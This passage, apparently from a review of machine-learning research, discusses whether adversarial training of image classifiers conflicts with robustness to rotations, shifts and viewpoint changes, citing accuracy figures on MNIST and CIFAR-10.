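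The gain depended on attacking all the crops together. When Yao and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each crop, accuracy under PGD on MNIST was 93.4%, hardly better than the 93.2% from ordinary adversarial training. They suggest that separate attacks can pull the network's weights in conflicting directions. Small rotations worked about as well as crops. With four rotations of up to 4 degrees, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 54.4%, while rotations of up to 30 degrees had little effect. Yao and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients when they tested with transfer attacks and an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. They didn't measure how well the networks recognised rotated pictures.

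It is less clear whether the two kinds of robustness conflict. Engstrom's team compared ordinary networks with ones trained to resist pixel perturbations. When pictures were rotated to the worst angle but not shifted, accuracy on MNIST was 71.0% for the ordinary network and 72.0% for the one trained on perturbations. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 24.7% and 21.0%. The lower score on CIFAR-10 doesn't show a special weakness to rotation, because the network trained on perturbations was also 12 points less accurate on unmoved pictures. Under the worst shifts alone, however, the ordinary network was 89.8% accurate on MNIST and the one trained on perturbations only 34.1%. This resembles the proof described earlier, in which resisting small pixel changes makes a classifier vulnerable to shifts.

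In *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021) found signs that adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to changes of viewpoint. They rendered four objects from seven horizontal angles, from 70 degrees on one side to 70 degrees on the other, and measured how much a network's scores for its ten most likely labels changed. For three of the four objects, the scores varied more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one. The test is small, and a change in the scores doesn't always change the label. The adversarially trained networks in the ViewFool study also did poorly from bad viewpoints, which points in a similar direction.

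The size of the rotation may explain some of the disagreement. Yao's team improved resistance to perturbations by adding rotations of up to 4 degrees to adversarial training, while Kamath and colleagues reduced it by adding rotations of up to 180 degrees. A network of fixed size may have the capacity to stay robust to perturbations while learning small rotations, but not while learning every orientation. Yao's team offer a similar explanation for why rotations of up to 30 degrees helped so little. The two studies also used different networks and training methods, so confirming this explanation would require a test that varies the angle and the network's size separately.
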